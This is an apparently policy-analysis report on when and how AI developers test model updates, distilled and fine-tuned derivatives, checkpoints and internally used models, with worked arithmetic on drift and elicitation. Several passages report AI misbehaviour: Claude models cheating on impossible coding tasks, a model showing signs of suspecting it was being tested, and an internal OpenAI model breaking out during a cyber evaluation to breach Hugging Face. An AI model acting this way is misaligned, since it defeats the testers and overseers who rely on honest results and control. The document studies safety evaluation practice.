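| Point release | The developer trains the model further and gives it a slightly higher version number | Usually a small rise in many skills, occasionally a large one in a single field |
| Fine-tuning | The developer trains the model on narrower material, such as code | Can lift one skill well above the original model's |
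| Distillation | A small model learns to imitate a larger one | Usually below the larger model, but perhaps far above older models of the same size |
| Compression | The developer stores the weights less precisely ("quantizes" them) or removes parts of the model | Often slightly lower per attempt, but each attempt costs less |
| New tools or agent software | The model gets a web browser, say, or software that lets it plan and retry | Lets the model act on what it knows |
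| Customer fine-tuning | Customers train their own copy through the developer's service | Can add specialist skill and remove the habit of refusing |
| Longer running time | Users give the model more time or more attempts | Raises the chance of at least one success |
| Released weights | Anyone can download the model | Any of the above, by people the developer can't monitor or stop |

Running time is the easiest of these to put numbers on. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.1 a research task about getting a four-legged robot to walk. On the easier version, the model beat the company's threshold in one trial out of 30, much as Claude Opus 4 had. If the true success rate is 1 in 30, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

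1 − (29/30)^n

The chance of at least one success is 3% for a single attempt, 64% for 30 attempts and 97% for 100. One success is weak evidence of the success rate. More attempts help only a user who can tell which one worked, and a subtle mistake in a recipe for a pathogen is harder to spot than a robot falling over.

By the same arithmetic, a compressed model can be more dangerous than the more capable original. Suppose the original succeeds at a harmful task 5% of the time and each attempt costs $10, while a compressed copy succeeds 4% of the time and costs $1 per attempt. For $10, a user of the copy gets ten attempts and a 34% chance of at least one success. A test that compares success rates per attempt would show that the copy is weaker.

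Even the instructions that a product team writes for a model can change its behaviour a lot. Anthropic gave Opus 4.1 some impossible coding tasks, and it cheated 52% of the time with minimal instructions and 18% of the time when instructed not to cheat. This is a change in behaviour, not in dangerous capability, but it took only a few lines of text and no further training.

The best general figures for gains from fine-tuning and tools are still those in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, which estimated that most techniques improve performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. A developer can test the effects of its own fine-tuning and tools more easily than those of whatever its customers will try next. Anthropic's 2025 policy dealt with this by leaving some headroom in the full assessment, in case somebody stole the model or changed it through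 the company's fine-tuning service in the following months, though the company admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate. It also warned that if the weights of a model needing its stronger safeguards were public, passing the required attack tests might be "difficult or impossible", because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily.

### A large gain that everyone expected

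OpenAI's examples of deployments that need testing include incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant" increases in capability. The word "unexpectedly" is odd because it excludes large increases that staff predicted. If staff correctly forecast that a small distilled model will be three times as good at finding software flaws as the one it replaces, OpenAI's example doesn't cover the new model.

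The other examples might not cover it either. OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to release, but it could decide that a small model isn't a frontier model, as it did with GPT-4.1. It also tests agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, but a small model catching up with larger ones doesn't advance the frontier. Its example about new deployment conditions concerns existing models.

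That leaves the general "plausible chance" rule, with its exception for risks OpenAI has already addressed. If tripling the model's skill could bring it to the High threshold for cybersecurity, the rule applies, even if nobody expected the gain. So the text covers the dangerous case, but someone has to apply the general rule and not use the examples as a checklist.

OpenAI probably included the word "unexpectedly" because it assumed that staff would already have planned for any large gain they expected. This is partly sensible, but a gain is only unexpected relative to a forecast, and OpenAI doesn't require anyone to write the forecast down before seeing the results. Afterwards, people can easily believe they saw a result coming. Perversely, the example also covers fewer of a team's updates as the team gets better at forecasting. Deleting the word would solve both problems.

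In a footnote to the same example, OpenAI says that models it distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from a model it has found to be below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. This time the increase need not be unexpected, so the footnote would not exempt the small model in the example, even though the main text leaves it off the list.

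The footnote's phrase "safety measures" may or may not include tests. If it excludes them, OpenAI still has to test a derivative model that the general rule covers, and the footnote means only that the company doesn't expect to need new safeguards afterwards. If it includes them, OpenAI can skip the tests too, but it would then need another basis for its "reason to believe".

OpenAI's presumption also groups together changes that work differently. It is mostly sound for quantized copies, which are hardly ever more skilled than the original, and for distilled models, which usually can't do much that their teachers can't. Fine-tuning, however, is meant to make a model better at something. A model 95% of the way to a threshold needs a gain of only about 5% to reach it, yet the presumption is the same for that model as for one that is nowhere near.

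By 2026 the footnote mattered less for OpenAI's strongest models because the company had already placed several of them at High for cybersecurity. The footnote can't exempt derivatives of those models from cybersecurity tests, though the exception for risks already addressed still might.

### Tools, features and released weights

OpenAI's wording on product changes is better because it depends on whether the earlier evidence still applies, not on how big the change looks. Enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding a significant feature calls for tests if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

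OpenAI has applied the idea to products as well as models, and giving a model a product feature such as a browser can change what it can do in the world more than some extra training would. When it announced its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it had published its findings for releases including Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, and deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. GPT-4.1, a new model for developers to build on, was released the day before that announcement without a system card.

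Whether a new tool calls for new tests depends on how OpenAI tested the model before. The company says its tests should use the strongest settings and the best agent software available at the time. If the earlier tests did, adding an ordinary tool a month later probably brings the model no closer to a threshold. But if the tool is much better than anything the testers had, the old result is weak evidence of what the new product can do. OpenAI accepts this in principle, since it treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. It also matches the tests to the planned release, adding fine-tuning if the weights will be public. A model that OpenAI tested only for use through its own service would therefore need more testing before the company could release its weights.

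Agent software raises a further difficulty because much of what it improves is how long a model can work alone. In 2025 OpenAI moved long-range autonomy from the capabilities that have their own thresholds to a research category, so an agent could get much better at working unsupervised without crossing any threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was advancing fast and that OpenAI should track it at the top level. OpenAI's defence is that the threat isn't understood well enough to measure properly. It does still take autonomy into account by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards, but only once a model reaches High in one of the other categories.

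Anthropic has a similar gap in cybersecurity. Its 2025 policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so the company ran only some of its cyber tests on Opus 4.1. Its current list of capability thresholds also omits cybersecurity. A version of Claude that Anthropic fine-tuned for hacking might still count as "significantly more capable" and so need an extra analysis, but that analysis would have no specific level of hacking skill to compare the model with.

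Google DeepMind treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, however much post-training has followed. A new version goes through the company's two-part screening.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind required a further assessment of any later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. In April 2026, it added the condition that the change must undermine the case for acceptable risk. A version that became much better at coding needed an assessment under the older wording, but no longer needs one if staff believe that it is still safely short of every threshold. Google DeepMind's list of changes doesn't include the new condition. The closest entry is about including more detail on the company's risk management process.

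Distilled models might not fit Google DeepMind's categories. A small model trained on a large one's answers has had its own training run, so it may not count as a version of the large model. It may not count as a new frontier model either, because the company defines those as having general capabilities near or above those of its other models. For models that aren't on the frontier, Google DeepMind says it "may" check for a material change.

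A new tool does not prompt a check by itself either, because the checks follow post-training runs. Google DeepMind tries to anticipate tools by testing a model with the software people are likely to build around it. This takes less work than retesting after every product launch, and it works well if Google DeepMind predicts that software correctly. Microsoft's wording, a material change to a deployed model's risk profile, is broader because such a change could come from a new tool or a release of weights as well as from more training.

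### What the retest of Claude Opus 4.1 found

Claude Opus 4.1 is the clearest case of an update exempt from a full assessment, though Anthropic tested it anyway. Some of its dangerous-capability scores rose and others fell. On a compiler-writing task, the share of basic tests passed rose from 64% to 74%, while the share of advanced tests passed fell from 9% to 7%. On a task about speeding up low-level code, the best speedup fell from 73x to 58x. Anthropic attributed the lower scores to normal fluctuation, which is plausible.

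Anthropic also compared the behaviour of Opus 4.1 with that of Opus 4. It had another AI model hold 1,160 simulated conversations with each, many of them involving extreme scenarios, such as requests for help with obtaining nuclear weapons. Opus 4.1 cooperated with serious misuse about 25% less often. It also showed slightly more signs of suspecting it was being tested, which Anthropic called concerning because it could make the results less valid.

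The most useful finding may have been an error in the old model's published results, which Anthropic discovered while preparing the comparison. It had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of impossible coding tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. The new model's 18% would have looked like a sharp deterioration from 5%, but it was close to the corrected figure. Anthropic also found that it had shown the wrong scores for two of the five criteria in its test of models' ability to get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks.

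So a retest can be worthwhile even if an update really is minor, because it also checks the assessment that the exemption is based on. Nobody would have been obliged to find these errors. Anthropic also relied on the earlier work by treating the outside assessments of Opus 4 as still relevant to Opus 4.1.

Whether an update counts as an advance can depend on which model it is compared with. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8, a later point release, was no advance on Claude Mythos Preview but that, without safeguards, it was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber tests. A company that compares every update with its strongest model will find that most updates are not advances.

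### How small changes add up

Drift is what happens when many changes, each small enough to be exempt, add up to one that isn't. With a series of similar updates the problem is mostly the choice of baseline model, as in the earlier example of releases that each bring 1.8x. It is harder to see when the changes are of different kinds and different teams make them. Here is an invented model attempting a difficult cyberattack:

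| Stage | Chance of success per attempt | Attempts a user can afford | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the full assessment | 2.0% | 1 | 2% |
| After a point release that is 30% better | 2.6% | 1 | 3% |
| After new agent software adds another 50% | 3.9% | 1 | 4% |
| After a price cut | 3.9% | 10 | 33% |

The attack has become about 16 times as likely to succeed. The price cut contributes most to the increase, but on the original model it would have raised the chance of success to only 18%. A developer comparing versions of the model would find the 30% improvement and probably consider it incremental. The team that wrote the agent software might never have considered whether its work affected safety, and whoever cut the price almost certainly didn't.

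Drift can also hide in measurement error. Anthropic's creative biology test gave each version of Opus a score with an uncertainty of 0.09. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores is:

√(0.09² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.13

Suppose each update raises the true score by 0.04. Comparing each version with the previous one will rarely show a clear gain, however many updates the company makes, but comparing it with the last fully assessed version should show one by the fourth update, when the total gain is 0.16. A fixed baseline therefore counts slow progress in full and makes it easier to detect. This works only while the company keeps using the same test and the models don't saturate it.

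The companies' texts differ on whether small gains count together:

| Text | What the company compares an update with | Do small gains add up? | Can a tool or product change count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The last fully assessed model | Yes, and after six months the size of the gain no longer mattered | Yes, as part of the six months of improvements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | All models whose risks it has publicly analysed | Not between releases, but regular Risk Reports cover every public model | Not explicitly |
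| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A capability threshold, under the general rule; for updates, no baseline model | Yes under the general rule, otherwise unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI's legal compliance document, 2026 | The model as it was at the last update of its report | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | The last fully assessed version | Yes | Only if the company notices it in other ways |

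OpenAI's general rule is, in principle, the most resistant to drift, because it applies whenever a model could reach a threshold, however many steps it took to get there. In practice, someone has to apply the rule again after each small change, and people tend to ask how much has changed since last time. The footnote encourages this by letting staff reason from the parent model, and it sets no limit on how many generations of derivatives can rely on the same finding.

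Anthropic's current rule for extra analyses is more likely to miss gradual gains, since a series of modest releases might never include one that is "significantly more capable" than everything before it. The regular Risk Reports protect against this.

In its legal compliance document, OpenAI adds a regular check that the Preparedness Framework lacks. Every six months, it decides whether to update the report on each of its most capable frontier models. It also updates reports on models that come under EU law if further post-training, or a new integration into its own systems, has materially undermined the reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but doesn't promise to.

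Under one of the exceptions to the six-monthly update, OpenAI need not update a report if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception could become routine. If OpenAI released a more capable model every two months, about half of all check dates would fall within a month of the next release. The new model would get its own report, but the old model might stay on sale for a long time with an outdated report.

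### The case for exempting minor changes

Full assessments take a lot of work, and most updates don't justify one. A company that makes 24 updates a year and spends a month fully assessing each would need two teams doing nothing else, and for nearly all of those updates the teams would report that little had changed. Frequent assessments also leave less time for building better tests, as Anthropic reported about its three-month schedule.

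Delay can also make the public less safe. In Anthropic's single-question tests, Opus 4.1 gave a harmless response to 98.8% of harmful requests, up from 97.3% for Opus 4, so the failure rate fell by more than half. If Anthropic had needed another month for a full assessment, customers would have spent that month using the version that failed more often. Developers also need to fix newly discovered jailbreaks quickly, and a rule that treated every fix as a new model would discourage them from doing so.

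A company can avoid some repetition by analysing a whole family of models at once. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models. This could work well if the analysis stated in advance how much better a model could get, and with which tools, before its conclusions no longer held. An update within those limits would need only a quick check, while one outside them would need a full assessment even if it was only slightly better than the previous update.

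These are good reasons to exempt a minor change from a *full* assessment, but much weaker reasons to run no tests, because automated tests take little effort and can be informative. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company based its first warning about Astra on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. Astra was a new model and the signal was strong, so a similar effort might miss a subtle change in an update. But a few days of testing is a modest burden even for a company that updates its models twice a month, particularly if much of the work is automated.

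The tests could also vary with the change. For a quantized copy, it might be enough to confirm that it scores no higher than the original and to work out what users could do with a model that is cheaper to run. A model fine-tuned on biology needs biology tests, and a new agent needs tests with its actual tools. Releasing weights deserves the most work, since the developer can't take them back if it finds a problem later.

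California requires developers to publish a transparency report for any new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic had proposed a similar rule for updating published documents. Neither rule's wording makes clear how to count a long series of small modifications. A developer could resolve this itself by keeping a running list of every change since the last full assessment, including changes to tools and prices, and testing the combined product against the version it originally assessed.

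## Which version is tested, and at what stage

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and testers can assess only a few. By the time the results come in, the developer may have trained the model further, or its staff may have been using it for weeks. A developer can therefore run every test it promised and still test the wrong version or get the results too late to act on them.

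### From pretraining to general release

Post-training follows pretraining and usually produces several candidate versions, any of which the company might release. Staff often use a candidate for their own work (internal deployment) before selected outsiders get it in a limited preview and everyone gets it in a general release. These stages overlap, since staff may use one checkpoint while the company is still training another.

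| Stage | What an assessment can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Whether general ability is rising faster than expected | What the model will do after post-training |
| Post-training | How particular dangerous skills are developing | What the rest of the training will add |
| Candidate version | Nearly what users will get | The effect of last-minute changes |
| Internal deployment | How the model handles long, real tasks, and whether it speeds up research | How hostile outsiders would use it |
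| Limited preview | Uses that staff didn't think of | Rare misuse that appears only among millions of users |
| General release | Actual misuse | Anything in time to prevent the release |

If a test halfway through post-training finds a dangerous capability, the company has weeks to build safeguards, but the model it tested will soon be out of date. Testing the finished version is more accurate, but if the result is bad, the company has to hold back a product that customers are expecting.

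The UK government's basic reason for testing a model more than once is that new capabilities and risks can appear both during its development and after its deployment. When METR compared early safety policies, its examples of testing times were during training, before deployment and after deployment, and did not include internal deployment.

The frameworks differ most in how early they make a test compulsory:

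| Text | Earliest compulsory test of a new model |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Before deployment; before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| Anthropic, 2023 | During training, at every 4x in effective compute |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Before, during and after training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Before deployment; during development only if forecasts justify it |
| Microsoft, 2026 | At several points during training |
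| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Before the first external release, except for low-risk releases |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No fixed stage; evaluations feed into regular Risk Reports |

Anthropic and OpenAI both began with compulsory tests during training and later dropped them. OpenAI's 2025 rule lets the company decide whether to test during development and which checkpoint to use, since it specifies only "an appropriate" one. A checkpoint from early in post-training and one from the last week would both satisfy the wording, though the early one might show very little.

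### The checkpoint problem

Suppose a full assessment takes 30 days and the company wants to release its model the moment training ends. It can't do both with the finished version, so it has roughly three options:

| What the company tests | Delay to the release | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished model, in full | 30 days | Only what the testers fail to draw out |
| A checkpoint from 30 days before the end, in full | None | Everything the model gains in the last 30 days |
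| The same checkpoint in full, then the finished model for three days with automated tests | 3 days | Late gains that automated tests can't detect |

A company can get most of the benefit of testing the finished model by running only the automated tests on it, with a delay of three days. These tests only have to show whether the model has changed enough to undermine the earlier assessment. If it has, the company can repeat the slow tests too.

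How much a model gains in its last 30 days varies a lot. Anthropic informally estimates that post-training adds about 3x a year, which is about 1.1x a month, but this is an average over several years. A new model may get most of its post-training in one stretch between the end of pretraining and its release, so a checkpoint from the middle of that stretch could lack much of the final model's capability.

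Testing several checkpoints is much more informative than testing one. Suppose a company treats a score of 50% on a hacking test as a warning, and tests a model a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through post-training. The scores are 20%, 31% and 42%. All three are below the warning level, and a company that had tested only the last checkpoint might see no cause for concern. But the score has risen by 11 points with each quarter of post-training, so the finished model should score about 53%. The trend could flatten or jump, so the company would still need to test the final version, but it would have reason to expect a score above the warning level.

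Companies that test an early version often say that it was almost the same as the one they released. This is a claim that they can check, though it takes more data than people might think. Suppose the checkpoint answers 40% of 200 questions correctly and the final model 46%. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty (one standard error) in the difference is:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.049

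The six-point gap is only 1.2 times this uncertainty. A gap at least that big would appear by chance about 22% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. With 2,000 questions, the same gap would be 3.8 times the uncertainty and almost certainly real. So finding "no significant difference" in a small test doesn't show that two versions are nearly identical.

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 is unusually clear about which versions OpenAI tested. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests and external red-teaming on a near-final checkpoint, and some of its other safety tests on the version it released on 5 December. It said the released version used the same base model but followed instructions and formats better, and it concluded that the earlier results still applied.

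That was probably a fair decision, and naming the versions allowed readers to judge it, but a comparison of scores would have been stronger than the explanation given. Small improvements in following instructions can matter a great deal for long tasks such as a cyberattack. A model that misreads one instruction in ten will rarely finish a task with thirty steps, while one that misreads one in a hundred usually will.

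A developer may also deliberately test a different version from the one it releases. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, which may require a separate variant. This makes the test more cautious. But if the company builds the variant from an old checkpoint and doesn't have time to build another, the test will miss any skills the model gained after that checkpoint.

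### Days instead of months

The best-known complaint about testing the wrong version came from a Financial Times report in April 2025. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the report's main finding was that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester told the Financial Times that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

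The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the model with the short testing period was o3. People involved in the work said the tests were less thorough and resources were too few. A former technical employee also said it was bad practice for OpenAI to test checkpoints that it then developed further.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

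Comparing six months with a few days is a little unfair, because an automated test can finish overnight and hundreds can run at once. A company with better tools should need less time. But automation doesn't speed up a laboratory trial with novices. If that trial takes four weeks and the company allows one week between finishing the model and releasing it, it has to skip the trial, delay the release or test an earlier checkpoint.

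The complaints about short testing and early checkpoints are connected, because testers can get more time by starting on an older model, but have only a few days if they wait for the final version. OpenAI could easily have answered the complaint about early checkpoints by publishing scores for the checkpoint and the final version side by side. Its assurance that the two were nearly identical may well have been true, but outsiders had to take it on trust.

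OpenAI published version 2 of its framework four days after the report. In it, the company says its tests should estimate what an attacker could extract from the "deployment candidate model", which suggests a late version. It doesn't say how finished a candidate has to be or set a minimum time for testing one.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". Within a week, anyone with a free Gemini account could use it. Google did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, with the release.

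Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the card was missing because the release was experimental. Google planned to publish one when the model became generally available. She added Google had already done safety testing and adversarial red-teaming.

The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. TechCrunch reported that experts found it sparse and noted that it didn't mention Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Google added results under the framework in a later version.

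In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was meeting them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

The letter and the reply were partly about different things. A company can test a model late, or it can test on time and publish late, and only the first exposes the public to a model whose dangers nobody has examined. Here are two invented companies:

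| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model | February | April |
| Releases it | March | March |
| Publishes the results | April | April |

Company A published information late, while Company B released an untested model, which is far worse. But outsiders see the same thing in both cases, a release in March and a document in April.

Google says it was like Company A, and nobody has shown otherwise. The record is much stronger evidence that Google published late than that it tested late. Still, "safety testing" can mean checking whether a chatbot produces hateful text, and in its April statement Google didn't say when it had run the tests for weapons and cyberattacks, or on which version. A line or two in a model card could settle this by giving the checkpoint and dates for each group of tests.

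The "experimental" label was the main reason the card came late. A preview for a few trusted testers is a sensible way to learn about a model, and the company can withdraw access if something goes wrong. But when anyone can sign up, people with bad intentions can get access. A release like the one in March 2025 would be hard to fit into Google DeepMind's current exception for low-risk releases. However, that exception concerns testing, so its limits alone don't prevent another late card.

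### Models that only staff can use

A duty to test before release assumes that the danger starts with release. That's roughly right for some dangers, since a model can't help a stranger build a weapon until the stranger is given access to it or steals it. But other dangers start well before release, so a test required only by then comes much too late.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's current practice, a model leaves its isolated research environment when staff begin using it in their real work, before the public has heard of it. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk.

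The breach of Hugging Face shows the limits of a release trigger even more plainly. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI didn't plan to release. A promise to test models before release would never have applied to it.

OpenAI's framework might not have covered the model in any other way. Its list of systems to assess includes internal agents only if they substantially advance the frontier, which a model of Sol's scale may not have done. Its general rule applies to deployments, and an experiment inside a research environment arguably isn't a deployment.

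But an assessment wouldn't necessarily have prevented the breach, because the model broke out during a cybersecurity evaluation. Testing a model for hacking means asking it to hack, so an early test brings forward some of the danger along with the warning. That isn't a good reason to test later, when the model will be stronger, but a company can't assume its first test is harmless.

Some of OpenAI's duties begin before release. A model at the High threshold for cybersecurity needs protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment, and a model at High in any category needs suitable security while the company develops it. But these duties depend on OpenAI finding that a model has reached High, and it promises its automated tests only "prior to deployment". If staff read "deployment" as external release, they could use a model for months before anyone had to find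 out whether it needed the protections.

OpenAI's legal compliance document covers externally deployed models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around human oversight. OpenAI says that risk assessment "may" take place during development. A model that could design a weapon but showed no sign of evading oversight would mostly fall outside the document's scope until its release.

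The danger from automated AI research hardly depends on release, because the users who matter are the developer's own staff. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is a generational advance in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, sustained for several months. At that speed, a model that staff used for 12 weeks before its release could have helped to build three generations of successors, and an assessment just before release would examine the least capable of the four models.

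There are good reasons not to require a full assessment before any employee uses a model. Developers would have to assess many versions that they later abandon. Staff use also provides evidence that OpenAI relies on when it decides whether to release a model, so without that stage the company would know less when the public got access.

A compromise would require automated tests before a model leaves the research environment, and let a small group of staff use it while the slower tests run. Wider use would wait for the results. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for internal models instead starts from the company's own finding about the risk and ends with a publication. It could help outsiders understand a model that staff already use, but it doesn't delay the first use.

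### Astra, assessed during development

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest recent case of a company assessing a model while still developing it and changing its plans because of the result. The main dates are these:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |
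| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra meets the Critical threshold |

OpenAI moved quickly at first, announcing its conclusion the day after reaching it, although a later post dates the conclusion to the 7th. It paused internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, and that it had voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release.

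OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but it attributes that pause to the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part. The larger run stayed on hold for longer while the company set a higher standard for the training environment. OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that the Astra finding added to the pressure, but the company might have stopped much of this work even without the assessment.

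The 25 days between the first announcement and the confirmation show why a company needs both quick and slow tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

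If OpenAI had waited until just before release to start testing, it would have needed those weeks at a much worse time, and it would have kept developing Astra under rules meant for a less dangerous model. In this respect, the case strongly supports testing during development.

The alarm worked less well as an early warning. Astra may already have been at Critical when OpenAI first raised it. Training could have made the model somewhat stronger between August and September, but a few weeks of restricted work probably didn't turn a safe model into one that breaks into hardened systems. With a safety buffer, the alarm would have come earlier, but it seems to have come when the model was at about the dangerous level or above it.

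OpenAI's framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and stopped parts of it. On the day it confirmed the finding, it also judged the safeguards good enough for release. The company did not say when it had specified the standard, so it is unclear whether it followed the instruction. A company that tests during development can find itself identifying a danger and writing the rules for it at the same time.

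OpenAI also did not name the checkpoints behind its August and September results. This matters more than usual because the run it restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra. A finding of Critical should carry over to stronger versions, but the judgement that the safeguards are sufficient may not. OpenAI did say that the published scores came from the configuration for vetted security workers, not the one that ordinary users would get. Testing that configuration was the cautious choice because it was the more capable of the two.

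### The gates of November 2026

In November, OpenAI described reviews that take place when a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. These reviews depend less on anyone suspecting a danger in advance. Each one covers both the model and its safeguards, as 日本時事新聞 reports, and if the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

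The review before staff use is the more important addition because it would cover a model that OpenAI wants to use in its own work but never intends to sell, which a release trigger misses. It wouldn't cover a model that stays in research, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, because such a model never reaches a point where a review is required.

In September, OpenAI had argued that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This earlier check would cover models in research, which the gates don't. OpenAI presented it as an initial guideline. The full version would be a rigorous argument like those in aviation or nuclear power, which OpenAI treated as a goal.

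According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests how a model behaves and how easy it is to monitor before giving staff access. These checks are sensible, but a well-behaved model can still be very capable, and a review that relied on good behaviour could pass one without anyone reassessing what it can do. If the company trains a model for another month after it passes the review, the new version should have to pass too, at least if it scores noticeably higher.

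In late November, Anthropic's chief executive announced voluntary steps towards the AI laws he would like to see (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). One is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the promise of a 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He made the optimistic assumption that there would be six more generations of Claude after AI begins rapidly improving itself, in which case the waits would total 84 days over that whole period. Amodei himself described the wait as only a small first step.

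The wait, then, does little to slow progress, but it may be more useful as time for an assessment. Two weeks is plenty for automated tests, given that OpenAI got its first warning about Astra in a few days, but too short for a full assessment that takes a month. However, the rule limits use, and the wait ends after 14 days whether or not testers have finished. Even if Anthropic decided on the first day that a model posed significantly greater risks, its published analysis would not be due until day 30, more than two weeks after capabilities research could begin.

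The start of the period also needs a definition. "After training" could mean after pretraining, after post-training, or after the last update to a model that the company keeps improving. If the period starts at the end of pretraining, it could end before the model is useful. If it starts at the end of post-training, researchers might already have used a late checkpoint that was nearly as good, unless Anthropic applies the wait to checkpoints too.

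A better rule would let the research begin once the company has finished a stated set of tests on the version it wants to use, with 14 days as the minimum. Amodei has also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and says work with them has begun. They would be in a good position to record when staff first used a model and which checkpoint the testers had.

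## How hard the testers try to draw out a capability

When a model fails a dangerous task, either it lacks the ability or the testers haven't drawn that ability out. The value of a capability assessment therefore depends largely on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out what the model can do. A company can test the final version of a model on time and still wrongly conclude that it is safe because the testers gave it poor instructions or too few attempts.

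### Why a test score is a lower bound

Testers can often raise a model's score a lot without teaching it anything new. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on questions it could have answered, so testers need a version that rarely refuses. Clearer instructions stop the model from misreading the task. Tools let it check its work, and a longer running time lets it recover from mistakes. Fine-tuning on similar tasks helps it apply what it knows, though enough fine-tuning will also add new skills.

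Repeated attempts help too, as on the robot-walking task. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Independence between attempts is a big assumption. A model that averages 10% could have a one-in-ten chance on every task, or it could always solve one task in ten and never solve the rest. With ten attempts at each task, the first kind of model would solve about 65% of the tasks, while the second would still solve 10%.

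A short run of failures is also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures in a row the limit falls to 3%, but only for the model with the same prompts and tools, and someone with better ones might succeed far more often.

A score therefore shows the least that a model can do. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of such models' capabilities. It expected the problem to get harder, since it is difficult to predict what many cooperating copies with plenty of resources could achieve. The main exception is when a model has seen the answers in training, which may make its score too high. Anthropic's testers had to replace any task that turned out to be in the training data.

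### Ten tries at five tasks

Anthropic's 2023 test for autonomous replication shows how much these choices matter. Each task would take a skilled person two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought someone could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. Passing at least half of the tasks triggered the alarm, which meant three of the five placeholder tasks listed in the policy.

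Suppose an invented model has the same success rate on all five tasks, and every attempt is independent. The chance that it sets off the alarm is:

| Success rate per attempt | With one try per task | With ten tries per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Under 0.1% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 32% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 77% |
| 20% | 6% | 99% |

A model with a 10% success rate will probably set off the alarm if it gets ten tries per task and almost certainly won't if it gets one. Elicitation matters just as much. If clumsy prompts halve the success rate to 5%, the chance of an alarm falls from 77% to 32%, even though the testers still make all fifty attempts.

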